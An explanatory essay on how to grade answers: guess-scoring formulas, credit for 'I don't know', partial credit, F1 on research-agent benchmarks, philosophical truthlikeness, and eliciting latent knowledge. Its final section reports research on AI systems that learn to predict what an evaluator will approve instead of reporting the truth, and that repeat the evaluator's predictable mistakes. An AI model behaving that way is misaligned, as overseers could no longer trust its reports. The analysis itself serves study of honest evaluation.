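"Yale or Harvard" scores 0.68 × 5^0.5 = 1.52 on one formula and 0.68 − 0.9 × 2/4 = 0.23 on the other. It scores highest on both, but the best answer changes with the settings. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, "one of the four" scores highest when J is below 1.67, naming three schools does from 1.67 to 2.80, naming two does from 2.80 to 10.25, and "Yale" does above 10.25.

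Levi's formula never selects "Yale" alone here. Adding a school to a guess raises its score whenever the school's probability is more than q/n. With four schools and q no higher than 1, that threshold is at most 25%, so Harvard's 30% always exceeds it. The formula would select "Yale" alone only if q were above 1.2. Dorst and Mandelkern similarly object that Levi's approach doesn't allow anyone to guess "heads" on a fair coin. This caution is easier to defend in a rule about what to believe than in a rule about guessing, though a grader might welcome it in a medical test.

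Levi's formula gives a less defensible result for the question "Will Latif go to Yale?". It scores "yes" at 0.38 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.76. "Yes" then ranks below the contradiction "He will and he won't", which scores 0. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula also gives the contradiction 0, but it gives a higher score to every guess that has some chance of being true.

When the grader already knows whether a reply is true, P(p) is 1 or 0. At J = 5, the complete true answer to "Who signed?" scores 5^(7/8) = 4.09, "Ann signed" scores 2.24, "Someone signed" 1.22 and a tautology 1. "Cal signed" and "All three signed" are both false and score 0. Levi's formula with q = 0.9 gives them different scores, −0.45 for "Cal signed" and −0.11 for "All three signed", so the more specific falsehood is penalized less. Neither formula measures how close a false reply is to the truth.

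Olsson accepts that Levi's formula makes sense but objects to calling everything it selects an answer. Suppose a chemist thinks a liquid will turn red with 90% probability, white with 9% and blue with 1%. At q = 0.3 the formula selects "red", and at q = 0.2 it selects "red or white". Someone who wants to know the colour won't be satisfied with "red or white". Olsson suggests that it completely answers a more modest question: what is the strongest conclusion the evidence supports? If a test instructs a system to report the most it can justify, the system is answering that modest question, and "red or white" should get full marks if the evidence supports nothing stronger. If the test question is simply what colour the liquid will turn, the same answer should get partial credit.

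### Why a good guess never skips a likelier cell

"Yale, Stanford or NYU" has a 70% chance of being true, slightly more than "Yale or Harvard", but it is a strange guess because replacing NYU with Harvard raises the probability to 88%. The new guess is just as informative, since it still names three schools. The same kind of swap improves any guess that includes one cell and leaves out a likelier one.

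The argument works for any J and any formula that values true guesses above false ones and bases a guess's value only on whether it is true and how many cells it rules out. There are 15 ways to pick one or more of the four schools, and the argument rules out all but the four guesses in the table. If some cells were equally probable, more guesses would be allowed, since swapping one such cell for another changes neither a guess's probability nor the number of cells it rules out.

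"Not Yale" fails this test too. It is 62% likely but leaves out the most likely school, and at J = 5 it scores 0.93, less than "one of the four". But if the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "no" is a better guess than "yes", even though it means the same as "not Yale". This conflict matters when judging what an answerer believes.

A similar argument applies to padding. "Yale, and it's cold in London" rules out the same three schools as "Yale" but is less likely to be true, so its expected score is lower. A benchmark that marks replies this way therefore discourages irrelevant claims without a separate penalty, provided the grader checks whether the whole reply is true. If the grader checks only the part that answers the question, the remark about London doesn't lower the score. A true remark doesn't lower it either, so the scoring discourages only irrelevant claims that, by the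 system's own estimate, might be false.

### How the number of cells changes the score

In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts Dorst and Mandelkern's basic idea but argues that they measure informativity wrongly. One of Skipper's examples compares a coin with a die. At J = 4, "heads" scores 0.5 × 4^(1/2) = 1, the same as "heads or tails", so someone with this J is indifferent between a specific guess and a safe one. For a die roll at the same J, a single number scores 0.53, any four numbers score 1.06, and all six score 1. The best guess is therefore four numbers, although the guesser has no more evidence about the die than about the coin. Skipper thinks that at some setting, all guesses should be equally good whenever all cells are equally likely, just as a risk-neutral person is indifferent between fair bets.

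The other example is a golf tournament. Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and "someone else" has the remaining 1%. At J = 5, "Woods" scores 2.87 and "Woods or Mickelson" scores 1.69. Suppose we divide "someone else" into individual players who share the 1% equally. Woods and Mickelson have the same chances as before, but each extra cell reduces the difference in informativity between the two guesses. Once there are 157 other players, "Woods or Mickelson" overtakes "Woods", and a larger J only raises the number of players needed for this to happen.

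Skipper replaces the share of cells ruled out with a logarithm:

Skipper's score = P(p) × J^(log(n/k))

With natural logarithms, this equals P(p) × (n/k)^(log J). When comparing two guesses, adding cells that neither mentions multiplies both scores by the same amount, so it can't change which is higher. The formula also has the neutral setting Skipper wants, because when J is e (about 2.718), the score is P(p) × n/k, which is 1 for every guess about a fair coin or die. For the law schools, "Yale" scores highest once J exceeds about 2.32.

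The drawback is that a guess of a given size may never score highest. Suppose three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%. Skipper's formula can select the favourite or all three, depending on J, but never the first two horses. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can select any of the three sizes. They agree that it would be odd to name only one of two nearly equal horses, but they attribute this to a tendency to choose guesses that stand out from the alternatives. Skipper suggests that such a guess may just be a bad one.

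Skipper's repair covers only the cells that both guesses leave out. Suppose the law-school question has three options, "Yale", "Harvard" and "somewhere else", which puts Stanford's 20% and NYU's 12% into one cell of 32%. At J = 5, Dorst and Mandelkern's scores are now 1.11 for "Yale", 1.16 for "Yale or Harvard" and 1.20 for "Yale or somewhere else". The best guess is therefore the same combination of schools that was strange before. Skipper's formula also ranks "Yale or somewhere else" above "Yale or Harvard", because both leave two cells open and "Yale or somewhere else" is more probable.

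Levi's version can avoid this problem because M(p) doesn't have to count cells equally. If "somewhere else" gets a weight of 2/4 and the other two options get 1/4 each, "Yale or somewhere else" scores 0.70 − 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.025 at q = 0.9, the same as it did with four separate schools. "Yale or Harvard" still scores 0.23. The same weights would work in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula if informativity were the total weight of the cells ruled out instead of the share of cells ruled out.

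Weights make the score independent of how the test writer groups the options, but the writer still has to choose the weights. Equal weight for each law school seems fair if Latif's friends are simply curious. A landlord near Yale might care only about whether Latif is coming to Yale, and would give half the weight to Yale and half to all the other options combined.

### One best guess or several

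Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, argue that much of this dispute comes from trying to combine probability and specificity in a single formula. They keep the two separate and count a guess as permissible unless some other guess is at least as good on both and better on one. Economists call the set of permissible guesses a Pareto front. For the law schools, it consists of the same four guesses, found without using J.

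This approach avoids Skipper's objections because it requires only that specificity rise as a guess leaves fewer cells open. It also permits naming the first two of the three horses, which Skipper's formula forbids. However, it doesn't determine which permissible guess to make. Linnemann and Azhar suggest considering how much probability is lost with each gain in specificity. Going from four schools to three lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, from three to two by 20, and from two to one by 30. How large a loss is acceptable depends on the guesser and the occasion.

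They also point out that a guess can be permissible but still poor, because the probabilities behind it are poor. Someone who has no idea how many penguins would fit in a kitchen can estimate how many fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen, and then multiply the three estimates. This lets the person make a more specific guess with the same confidence. A grader who wants to reward that kind of work should compare how often two systems are right at the same level of specificity.

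Experiments support the idea of a trade-off but not every detail of Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a study with Neil Bramley and Christopher Lucas in which people saw a box of coloured balls and guessed the colour of a ball drawn at random, naming from one to four colours. When the box held three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. When it held nine balls of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the main colour. When it held six balls of one colour, three of another, two of a third and one of the fourth, about half named one colour and half named two.

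The most interesting box had five red balls, three blue, three yellow and one green. At J = 5, Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives 1.39 for "red", 1.49 for "red or blue" and 1.37 for "red, blue or yellow", so a two-colour guess scores highest. But people mostly named one colour or three. Quillien and colleagues explain this by treating a guess as a compressed description of the probabilities. "Red or blue" suggests that blue is more likely than yellow, when they are equally likely, while "red" and "red, blue or yellow" treat blue and yellow alike. Skipper's formula also fits this box, since two-colour guesses don't score highest at any value of J.

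So people make guesses of different sizes even when they see the same box. Dorst and Mandelkern's account predicts this, because each guesser sets J, the value of precision, and can change it from one question to the next. Speakers indicate the value they are using with phrases such as "surely Yale" and "I'd guess Yale, but it's hard to say". A benchmark has to compare systems' scores, so it has to set J itself. A system that doesn't know that value may lose marks just for having assumed a different one.

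### Penalties for wrong answers and credit for "I don't know"

Olsson says that in the early 1960s, Levi and the philosopher Carl Hempel considered only two kinds of option, accepting a complete answer and suspending judgment entirely. They left out partial answers such as "red or white." Many AI benchmarks still use these two options, and most give no credit for suspending judgment.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that grading a correct answer 1 and anything else 0 is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Under this grading, a system that assigns "Yale" a 38% probability of being correct has an expected score of 0.38 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the probability of being correct is above zero.

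A revised version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use such all-or-nothing grades. It also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini because it often declined to answer, while o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Yet o4-mini had a slightly higher share of correct answers.

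One remedy is to give credit t for "I don't know", with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system that is confident to degree P expects P from answering and t from declining, so it should answer only if P is greater than t. A grader can get the same effect by giving 0 for "I don't know" and subtracting a penalty L for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

P − L × (1 − P)

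which is positive if P is greater than L/(1 + L). The two schemes are equivalent when t = L/(1 + L), or L = t/(1 − t).

| Credit for "I don't know" (t) | Equivalent penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer if more than this sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% |

The row with a penalty of 1 corresponds to what Kalai and colleagues call the net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. They consider it better than plain accuracy but not right for every question, because some errors do more harm than others. For example, inventing the capacity of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

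One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which is called an open rubric. A prompt might tell the system that "I don't know" earns 75% credit. Systems then don't have to make their own assumptions about how much precision is worth, and graders can test whether a system adjusts its caution to the stakes. If the stated rule gives credit only for correct answers, a best guess follows the instructions and isn't a sign of overconfidence.

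Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. To reduce errors, they had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. Without a stated rule, this method reduced errors in all four models but also lowered the share of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

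With the rule stated, the method beat the ordinary prompt for every model and every penalty in the table. With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to pick the better answer instead of declining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the method, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored.

Such results have little influence if they stay in specialised tests. *Why language models hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that adding a few tests that reward uncertainty isn't enough, because developers will keep optimising for the main benchmarks. It suggests adding explicit scoring rules to existing benchmarks instead of building new ones.

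### Adding a grade for partial answers

Giving credit for "I don't know" solves only part of the problem, because a system often has enough information for a partial answer. In the law-school case with t = 0.5, "Yale" has an expected score of 0.38, so a system that must either name one school or decline should decline. It then can't report that Latif probably isn't going to NYU.

Dorst and Mandelkern's formula shows how to fill the gap. If we rescale it so that a complete true answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns t, a true answer that leaves k of n cells open earns

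t^((k − 1)/(n − 1))

The credit is 1 when one cell is open and t when all of them are. For four schools and t = 0.5, a true answer that names two schools earns 0.79 and one that names three earns 0.63. Multiplying by the probabilities gives the expected scores:

| Reply | Credit if true | Probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yale" | 1 | 38% | 0.38 |
| "Yale or Harvard" | 0.79 | 68% | 0.54 |
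| "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" | 0.63 | 88% | 0.55 |
| "I don't know" | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The best reply is now "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", which is more useful than no answer. Choosing t also fixes J, at about 2.5 in this case, so the grader has only one number to set and announce. If t is 0, the formula gives no credit to partial answers, just like a test that counts only complete answers.

Counting the cells of every reply may be too much work, so a benchmark can instead give all partial answers the same grade. That grade can determine which system scores higher. Suppose two systems each face 100 questions. System A answers 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly. System B answers 40 correctly, 30 partially and 10 incorrectly, and declines to answer 20.

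| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Number correct | 50 | 40 |
| Correct minus wrong, partial answers count as wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct minus wrong, partial answers count as "I don't know" | 0 | 30 |
| Correct minus wrong, partial answers earn half a mark | 0 | 45 |

Whether System A leads, ties or loses depends on the scoring rule. A report that gives all four counts lets readers apply their own rule, whereas a single index hides which rule was chosen. The partial grade should also exclude false replies that leave several cells open. If Latif goes to Yale, for example, "Stanford or NYU" is wrong even though it leaves two cells open.

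A single partial grade also rewards a barely informative reply as much as a nearly complete one. "Someone signed" rules out one cell of eight, and "Ann and Ben signed", taken literally, rules out six. If both earn half a mark, a cautious system will give the vaguer reply. Two or three partial grades, with an example of each in the grading instructions, would reduce this incentive.

### Accepting several levels of precision

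Questions about dates, places and quantities have a natural series of partial answers, each contained in the next. For the SimpleQA question about when the municipality of Tipacoque was created, "in November 1968", "in 1968" and "in the 1960s" are all true. A test can accept all of them and award credit according to how precise each one is.

The number of cells is a poor guide to how much credit each level deserves. Suppose the grader treats each of the 36,525 days from 1901 to 2000 as a cell and sets t at 0.5. The next table compares the credit formula above with one based on Skipper's logarithm, which becomes t^(log k/log n) after the same rescaling.

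| True reply | Days left open | Credit by share of cells | Credit by logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On 28 November 1968" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "In November 1968" | 30 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| "In 1968" | 366 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| "In the 1960s" | 3,653 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 36,525 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scoring by share of cells gives the decade nearly as much credit as the day, because the decade already rules out 90% of the century. A system that is certain of the decade should then name the day only if it is more than 93% sure of it. With the logarithm, the threshold is 58%. Training on the two formulas would produce very different habits, even though both give the same credit for the complete answer and for silence.

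Credit also depends on the range of dates the grader uses. If the grader extends it back to 1801, the credit for naming the decade rises from 0.93 to 0.97 by share of cells and from 0.58 to 0.60 by logarithm, although neither the reply nor the facts have changed. If it is already clear from the question that the municipality dates from the 1960s, "in the 1960s" rules out nothing and earns no more than "I don't know".

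It is often better to set the credits by hand, according to how the answer will be used. Suppose the day is worth 1, the year 0.8, the decade 0.6 and "I don't know" 0.5. A system that is 50% sure of the day, 80% sure of the year and 99% sure of the decade then has expected scores of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.59 for the three answers, so it should give the year. If the test instead gives full marks for a correct answer at any level of detail, the system should give the decade or something even vaguer, such as "in the twentieth century".

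A grader who doesn't want to set credits can report the results by level. Following Linnemann and Azhar's idea, the grader asks every system separately for the day, the year and the decade, and records how often each answer is true. If one system does better at all three levels, it is ahead on any reasonable weighting. If one is better at days and another at decades, the choice between them depends on the user. A clerk entering a founding date on a form needs the day, but the decade may be enough for someone writing a short history of the region.

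## Scoring false answers that are close to the truth

The Colombian municipality of Tipacoque dates from 1968. If a question asks for the year, "1969" and "1868" are both complete false answers, and the five-step test gives them the same result, although one is off by a year and the other by a century. Lists have the same problem. "Which of these 20 people signed?" has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and only one is true. If all 20 signed and a reply names 19 of them, a grader who reads the list exhaustively must mark it false, just like the reply "Nobody signed". Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for guesses gives both replies 0.

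The partition can't separate near misses from other false answers because it is only a collection of sets, in which the cell for 1969 is no nearer to the cell for 1968 than any other cell is. To give credit for a near miss, a grader has to assign each false cell a numerical distance from the true one.

### Precision, recall and F1

The usual repair for lists comes from research on search engines. As before, let T be the set of correct items and N the set of items that the reply names. Writing |N| for the number of items in N,

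precision = |N ∩ T| / |N|

recall = |N ∩ T| / |T|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the named items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the reply names. If 20 people signed and the reply names 19 of them and nobody else, precision is 1, recall is 0.95 and F1 is 1.9/1.95, or about 0.97.

F1 is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of precision and recall. This matters when a system names everyone to avoid missing anyone. If only 2 of the 20 signed, naming all 20 gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

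The distance behind F1 becomes visible if we rewrite the formula. Call a correct item that the reply leaves out an omission, and a wrong item that it includes an extra. Then

1 − F1 = (omissions + extras) / (|N| + |T|)

For the list of 19 names, this distance is 1/39. Two cells are close if their lists differ by few names relative to the lists' length. The distance treats all names alike, so leaving out the company's director adds no more to it than leaving out a witness. It also counts an omission the same as an extra item, which would be a bad rule for a list of dishes that contain nuts, where an omission is more dangerous.

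F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a name off the list. Suppose again that 2 of the 20 people signed, and the reply is "Nobody". The reply is right about 18 people, so a grader who counted correct verdicts would give it 90%, while F1 gives it 0. F1 is more sensible for most lists, because otherwise a system could score well on any question with many candidates by naming none of them.

F1 needs a special rule if nobody signed and the reply is "Nobody", since precision and recall are then both 0/0. When scoring GraphWalks, a test in which a model searches a large network for certain points, Anthropic gives an empty list full marks if the correct list is also empty.

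### A benchmark for research agents

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions for AI agents that search the web. Many ask for a full list, such as every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. A language model decides which of the agent's items match the reference list. Gupta and colleagues report the average F1 and sort the replies into four classes. The table illustrates these classes with lists of the planets.

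| Reply | Class | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight planets | fully correct | 1 |
| All eight and Pluto | correct with extraneous answers | 0.94 |
| All except Neptune | partially correct | 0.93 |
| Only Pluto | fully incorrect | 0 |

A partially correct reply can include extra answers as well as omit correct ones. The benchmark is stricter than F1 on questions with a single answer. It marks "Canberra or Sydney" wrong when the question asks for the capital of Australia, although the reply's F1 would be 0.67. Any wrong single answer has an F1 of 0, so F1 can't show which of the wrong answers "1969" and "1868" is closer to the truth.

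The next table gives three of the results from the January 2026 paper and one that Anthropic published in June.

| System | F1 | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 94.2% | 87.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.9% | 56.6% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 High Reasoning | 73.2% | 59.4% | 6.6% | 19.9% |

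GPT-5 gave slightly more fully correct replies than Gemini 3 Pro, though the difference is within the margin of error. But Gemini 3 Pro has the higher F1 because it was less likely to get everything wrong. Which model did better therefore depends on whether false answers that are close to the truth get credit.

*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a leaderboard run by OpenRouter, which sells access to many AI models, uses the same questions but gives no partial credit. In one example, the correct list was Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, and the agent named only Harvard and Yale. Its F1 would have been 0.57, but it scored 0. The best combination of model and search engine got 77.0% in August 2026. This score isn't comparable with the 87.0% for Claude Mythos 5, because OpenRouter let models read only excerpts from search results. OpenRouter also warns that all-or-nothing grading makes small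 differences between search engines noisy.

### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem under the name truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the number of planets as an example. "Nine" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "nine billion". It is arguably closer to the whole truth than the true statement that the number isn't nine.

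Karl Popper needed a concept of closeness to the truth because he thought that even our best scientific theories were probably false. If all falsehoods are equally far from the truth, replacing one false theory with another can't be progress. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, he proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and more, without any additional false ones, or if A lacks some of B's false consequences without losing any true ones.

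In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. The contract shows why. Ann and Ben signed and Cal didn't, so "All three signed" is wrong about one person and "Only Cal signed" is wrong about all three. "All three signed" ought to be closer, but it fails both ways of qualifying:

- It has the additional true consequence "Ann signed". But it also has the additional false consequence "Ann and Cal both signed".
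- It avoids the false consequence "Ann didn't sign". But it also loses "If Cal signed, Ann didn't", which follows from "Only Cal signed" and is true in simple logic because Cal didn't sign.

The same constructions work for any two false theories. Joining a new truth to an old falsehood with "and" makes a new falsehood, and an "if" sentence that starts with a falsehood is always true.

Popper then considered comparing statements only by their true consequences. Under this rule, a false statement becomes more truthlike whenever it becomes more specific, so "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" counts as more truthlike than "There are nine planets". A grader who used this rule would reward systems for adding more false claims to answers that are already wrong.

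### Counting errors, and Miller's objection

Tichý proposed comparing possibilities directly. Suppose the weather can be hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not, which gives eight cells. If the true cell is "hot, rainy, windy", the distance of any cell from the truth is the number of terms that differ from it. "Not hot, rainy, windy" has a distance of one, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" has a distance of three. For the contract, the same method counts the omitted and extra items, without dividing by the length of the lists.

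Miller objected that the count depends on the choice of terms. Define two new ones:

- The weather is *minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy or neither.
- The weather is *arizonan* if it is hot and windy or neither.

Anyone who knows whether it is hot, whether it is minnesotan and whether it is arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new terms describe the same eight cells. The true cell is now "hot, minnesotan, arizonan". If it is not hot but is rainy and windy, "hot" has a different truth value from "rainy" and "windy", so the weather is neither minnesotan nor arizonan. If it is not hot, not rainy and not windy, all three have the same truth value, so the weather is both minnesotan and arizonan.

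| In the original terms | Errors | In Miller's terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (true) | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The reply that was nearest to the truth is now the farthest from it, and vice versa. Someone who had grown up with Miller's terms could define "rainy" as "hot and minnesotan or neither", and "rainy" would look as artificial to them as "minnesotan" does to us. So it doesn't help to object that "minnesotan" is a compound of simpler terms.

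The objection matters for grading because both sets of questions produce the same partition, so the partition gives no reason to favour one set over the other. Overlaying "Is it hot?", "Is it rainy?" and "Is it windy?" produces the same eight cells as overlaying "Is it hot?", "Is it minnesotan?" and "Is it arizonan?".

One reply is that some terms pick out real features of the world and others don't. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that science has to discover which ones do. But then closeness is hard to estimate before science has finished. For example, suppose we learn only that it is rainy. In the original terms, "not hot, rainy, windy" is certain to have one error fewer than "not hot, not rainy, windy", whatever the rest of the weather is like. In Miller's terms it could have more errors, as the table shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence about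 which features are real, such as whether they are involved in cause and effect, could reduce this uncertainty.

Tichý replied differently in 1978, by denying that the two descriptions are equivalent. In the original terms, "hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbours, since they differ in one term. Their supposed translations differ in all three. If the identity of a possibility depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbours, the translations can't both be right, and no statement has two different distances from the truth. The partition theory can't use this reply, because both descriptions pick out the same set of worlds.

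Tichý's reply has an uncomfortable result even outside the partition theory. Two groups of forecasters could look at the same sky and make corresponding predictions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. To avoid that, we again have to say that one set of terms is better.

Peter Gärdenfors's work on conceptual spaces suggests a test for which terms are better. If two cases have a natural property, anything that lies between them has it too. In the original space, "hot" passes but "minnesotan" fails, because "hot, not rainy" lies between "hot, rainy" and "not hot, not rainy" and isn't minnesotan. But in a space built from Miller's terms, "rainy" fails in the same way, so we have to choose a space before we can use the test. Gärdenfors supports his claim about natural properties with evidence from language and psychology. Such evidence can help a grader predict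 which mistakes people will find small, but it doesn't show that those mistakes do little harm.

### False replies that leave several cells open

Even with an agreed distance between cells, a grader needs a rule for replies that leave more than one open. A simple rule is to average the errors over the open cells. If it is hot, rainy and windy, this gives:

| Reply | True? | Errors in the open cells | Average |
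|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot and rainy" | yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| "Hot" | yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| "Hot, rainy, not windy" | no | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | no claim | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| "Not hot" | no | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |

"Hot, rainy, not windy" scores better than "I don't know", which seems fair if someone only wants to know whether to take an umbrella. But a system that picks one of the eight cells at random makes 1.5 errors on average, the same as "I don't know". Guessing does better if the system has even a slight hint about one of the terms. A grader who wants systems to admit ignorance would have to add a penalty for false answers.

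Averaging also conflicts with ranking true answers by how much they say. "It is hot or not rainy" and "It is hot, windy or not rainy" are both true, and the first says more, but its average number of errors is higher, at 1.5 compared with 1.43. Ilkka Niiniluoto fixes this by averaging the smallest number of errors in any open cell with the sum of errors across all open cells. The more specific of two true answers then always does better. But "not hot, not rainy, not windy" now scores 3 and "not hot, not rainy" scores 3.5, so a false answer can count as closer to the truth after another error is added.

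Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner argue that there is no objective way to choose between such rules. A grader can avoid part of the problem by scoring true answers by what they rule out and using distance from the truth only for false ones.

### Giving a reason for the distance

A grader only needs to know which mistakes matter for the purpose of the test, not which terms describe the world best, and sometimes a term like "minnesotan" is the right one. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on exactly when the switches are in the same position. If both are up, the answer "both are down" makes two errors about the switches, and "only the top one is up" makes one. But someone who wants to know whether the light is on will get the right answer from "both are down" and the wrong one from the other reply.

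The date of Tipacoque has the same ambiguity. "1969" is much closer to 1968 than "1868" is if we count years, but the two are equally close if we count wrong digits. Counting years is better for a history of the region, while counting digits might be better for testing whether a system copies numbers accurately from a scanned document. Neither kind of closeness has any value for a telephone number, since dialing one wrong digit reaches the wrong person.

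If the asker has a decision to make, the grader can measure a false answer's distance from the truth by how much worse off it would leave the asker. In the earlier example of sending the contract to the bank, Cal didn't sign, so waiting is worth 2 and sending is worth −8. "All three signed" is wrong about one person, but an asker who believes it will send the contract and end up 10 worse off than if they had waited. "Nobody signed" is wrong about two people, but an asker who believes it will wait and lose nothing.

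The answer key should therefore state the distance measure and the reason for choosing it before the grader sees any replies. Otherwise the grader could pick a measure that favours a particular system. If there is no good reason to choose one measure over another, it is safer to give all false answers the same score and list the near misses separately, so that readers can decide how much credit they deserve.

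## From true answers to honest answers

The tests so far compare a reply with the facts. A test of honesty compares it with what the answerer believes, so a reply can pass one test and fail the other. A clerk who misreads a blurred signature and replies "All three signed" is honest but wrong. A clerk who believes that Cal signed and denies it to deceive the bank is dishonest, even if the denial happens to be true.

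Honesty matters most when the asker can't check the answer. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and defines truthful and honest answers separately.

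### Honesty as naming the most probable cell

The definitions use two models of the world, one of how things really are and one of what the AI system, or agent, believes about them. Both consist of variables with causal links and probabilities. A question names a variable Y, and an answer gives a value for it.

- An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent thinks most probable.

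Let P be the agent's probabilities and o what it observes. The answer y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = v | o) for every value v of Y

If two values tie for most probable, either is an honest answer.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When the referee follows a mistaken report, the call is honest but false, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but believes someone has bribed them, and so ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal. This call is also honest, but it is false because the referee's model of the world is wrong.

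A variable is one way to describe a partition, so the definitions apply directly to its cells. A truthful answer names the true cell, and an honest answer names the cell the agent thinks most probable. But this covers only complete answers, because every answer must be a value of Y. In the law-school example, where Latif has a 38% chance of going to Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU, the definitions don't apply to "Yale or Harvard" or "I don't know". Yet "I don't know" is clearly honest if the system has no idea where Latif will go, and dishonest if it is certain Latif will go to Yale.

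Friedl and colleagues note that an uncertain agent can interpret a question in several ways. The asker might want to know whether the agent believes any particular answer, how probable each answer is, or, for a quantity, what its expected value is. They assume that the asker wants a best guess, and say that each other interpretation would need its own definition of honesty. If the asker wants to know what the agent actually believes, "I don't know" could be the honest reply.

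### When honest answers are also true

Honest answers are always true if the agent has enough information and is capable enough. "Enough information" means that the agent's observations leave only one possible value for Y. The referee with fallible linesmen doesn't have enough information. "Capable" means that the agent gets close to the highest possible reward even when circumstances change. For example, if a weather station's wind gauge jams at zero, a capable agent that knows this will stop relying on the gauge.

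The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent this capable must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. It then takes three steps:

1. The observations settle the question, so the true value has a probability of 1 in the correct model.
2. The agent's probabilities are close to the correct ones, so it gives the true value a probability close to 1.
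3. Once that probability is above one half, no other value can be more probable, so the honest answer is the true one.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the facts and the answer affects only the agent's reward. This excludes the question about the bank, where the forecast can cause the failure it predicts.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even if the agent can't know the truth. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the agent does best by naming the cell it thinks most probable. Friedl and colleagues also cite a proof by Claudio Heinrich that no scoring rule can elicit a most probable value. That result can't apply to a finite list of cells, because the one-point rule elicits the most probable cell.

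### Why feedback can't guarantee honesty

The one-point rule needs someone who knows the right answer. Suppose a software engineer marks an AI system's verdicts on whether pieces of code are correct. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will think. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator. As long as the engineer is right, both systems give the same answers and get the same marks. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

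If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable system becomes an evaluation simulator, because repeating the mistakes earns more marks than correcting them. Random mistakes don't necessarily cause this, since the system can't predict them.

The main theorem is about an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. An evaluation simulator and the honest system then get the same marks, so training may still produce the simulator if it treats all systems that perform equally well as equally good.

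The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often. It also doesn't cover training that has some other way to favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution but suggest that researchers might get feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

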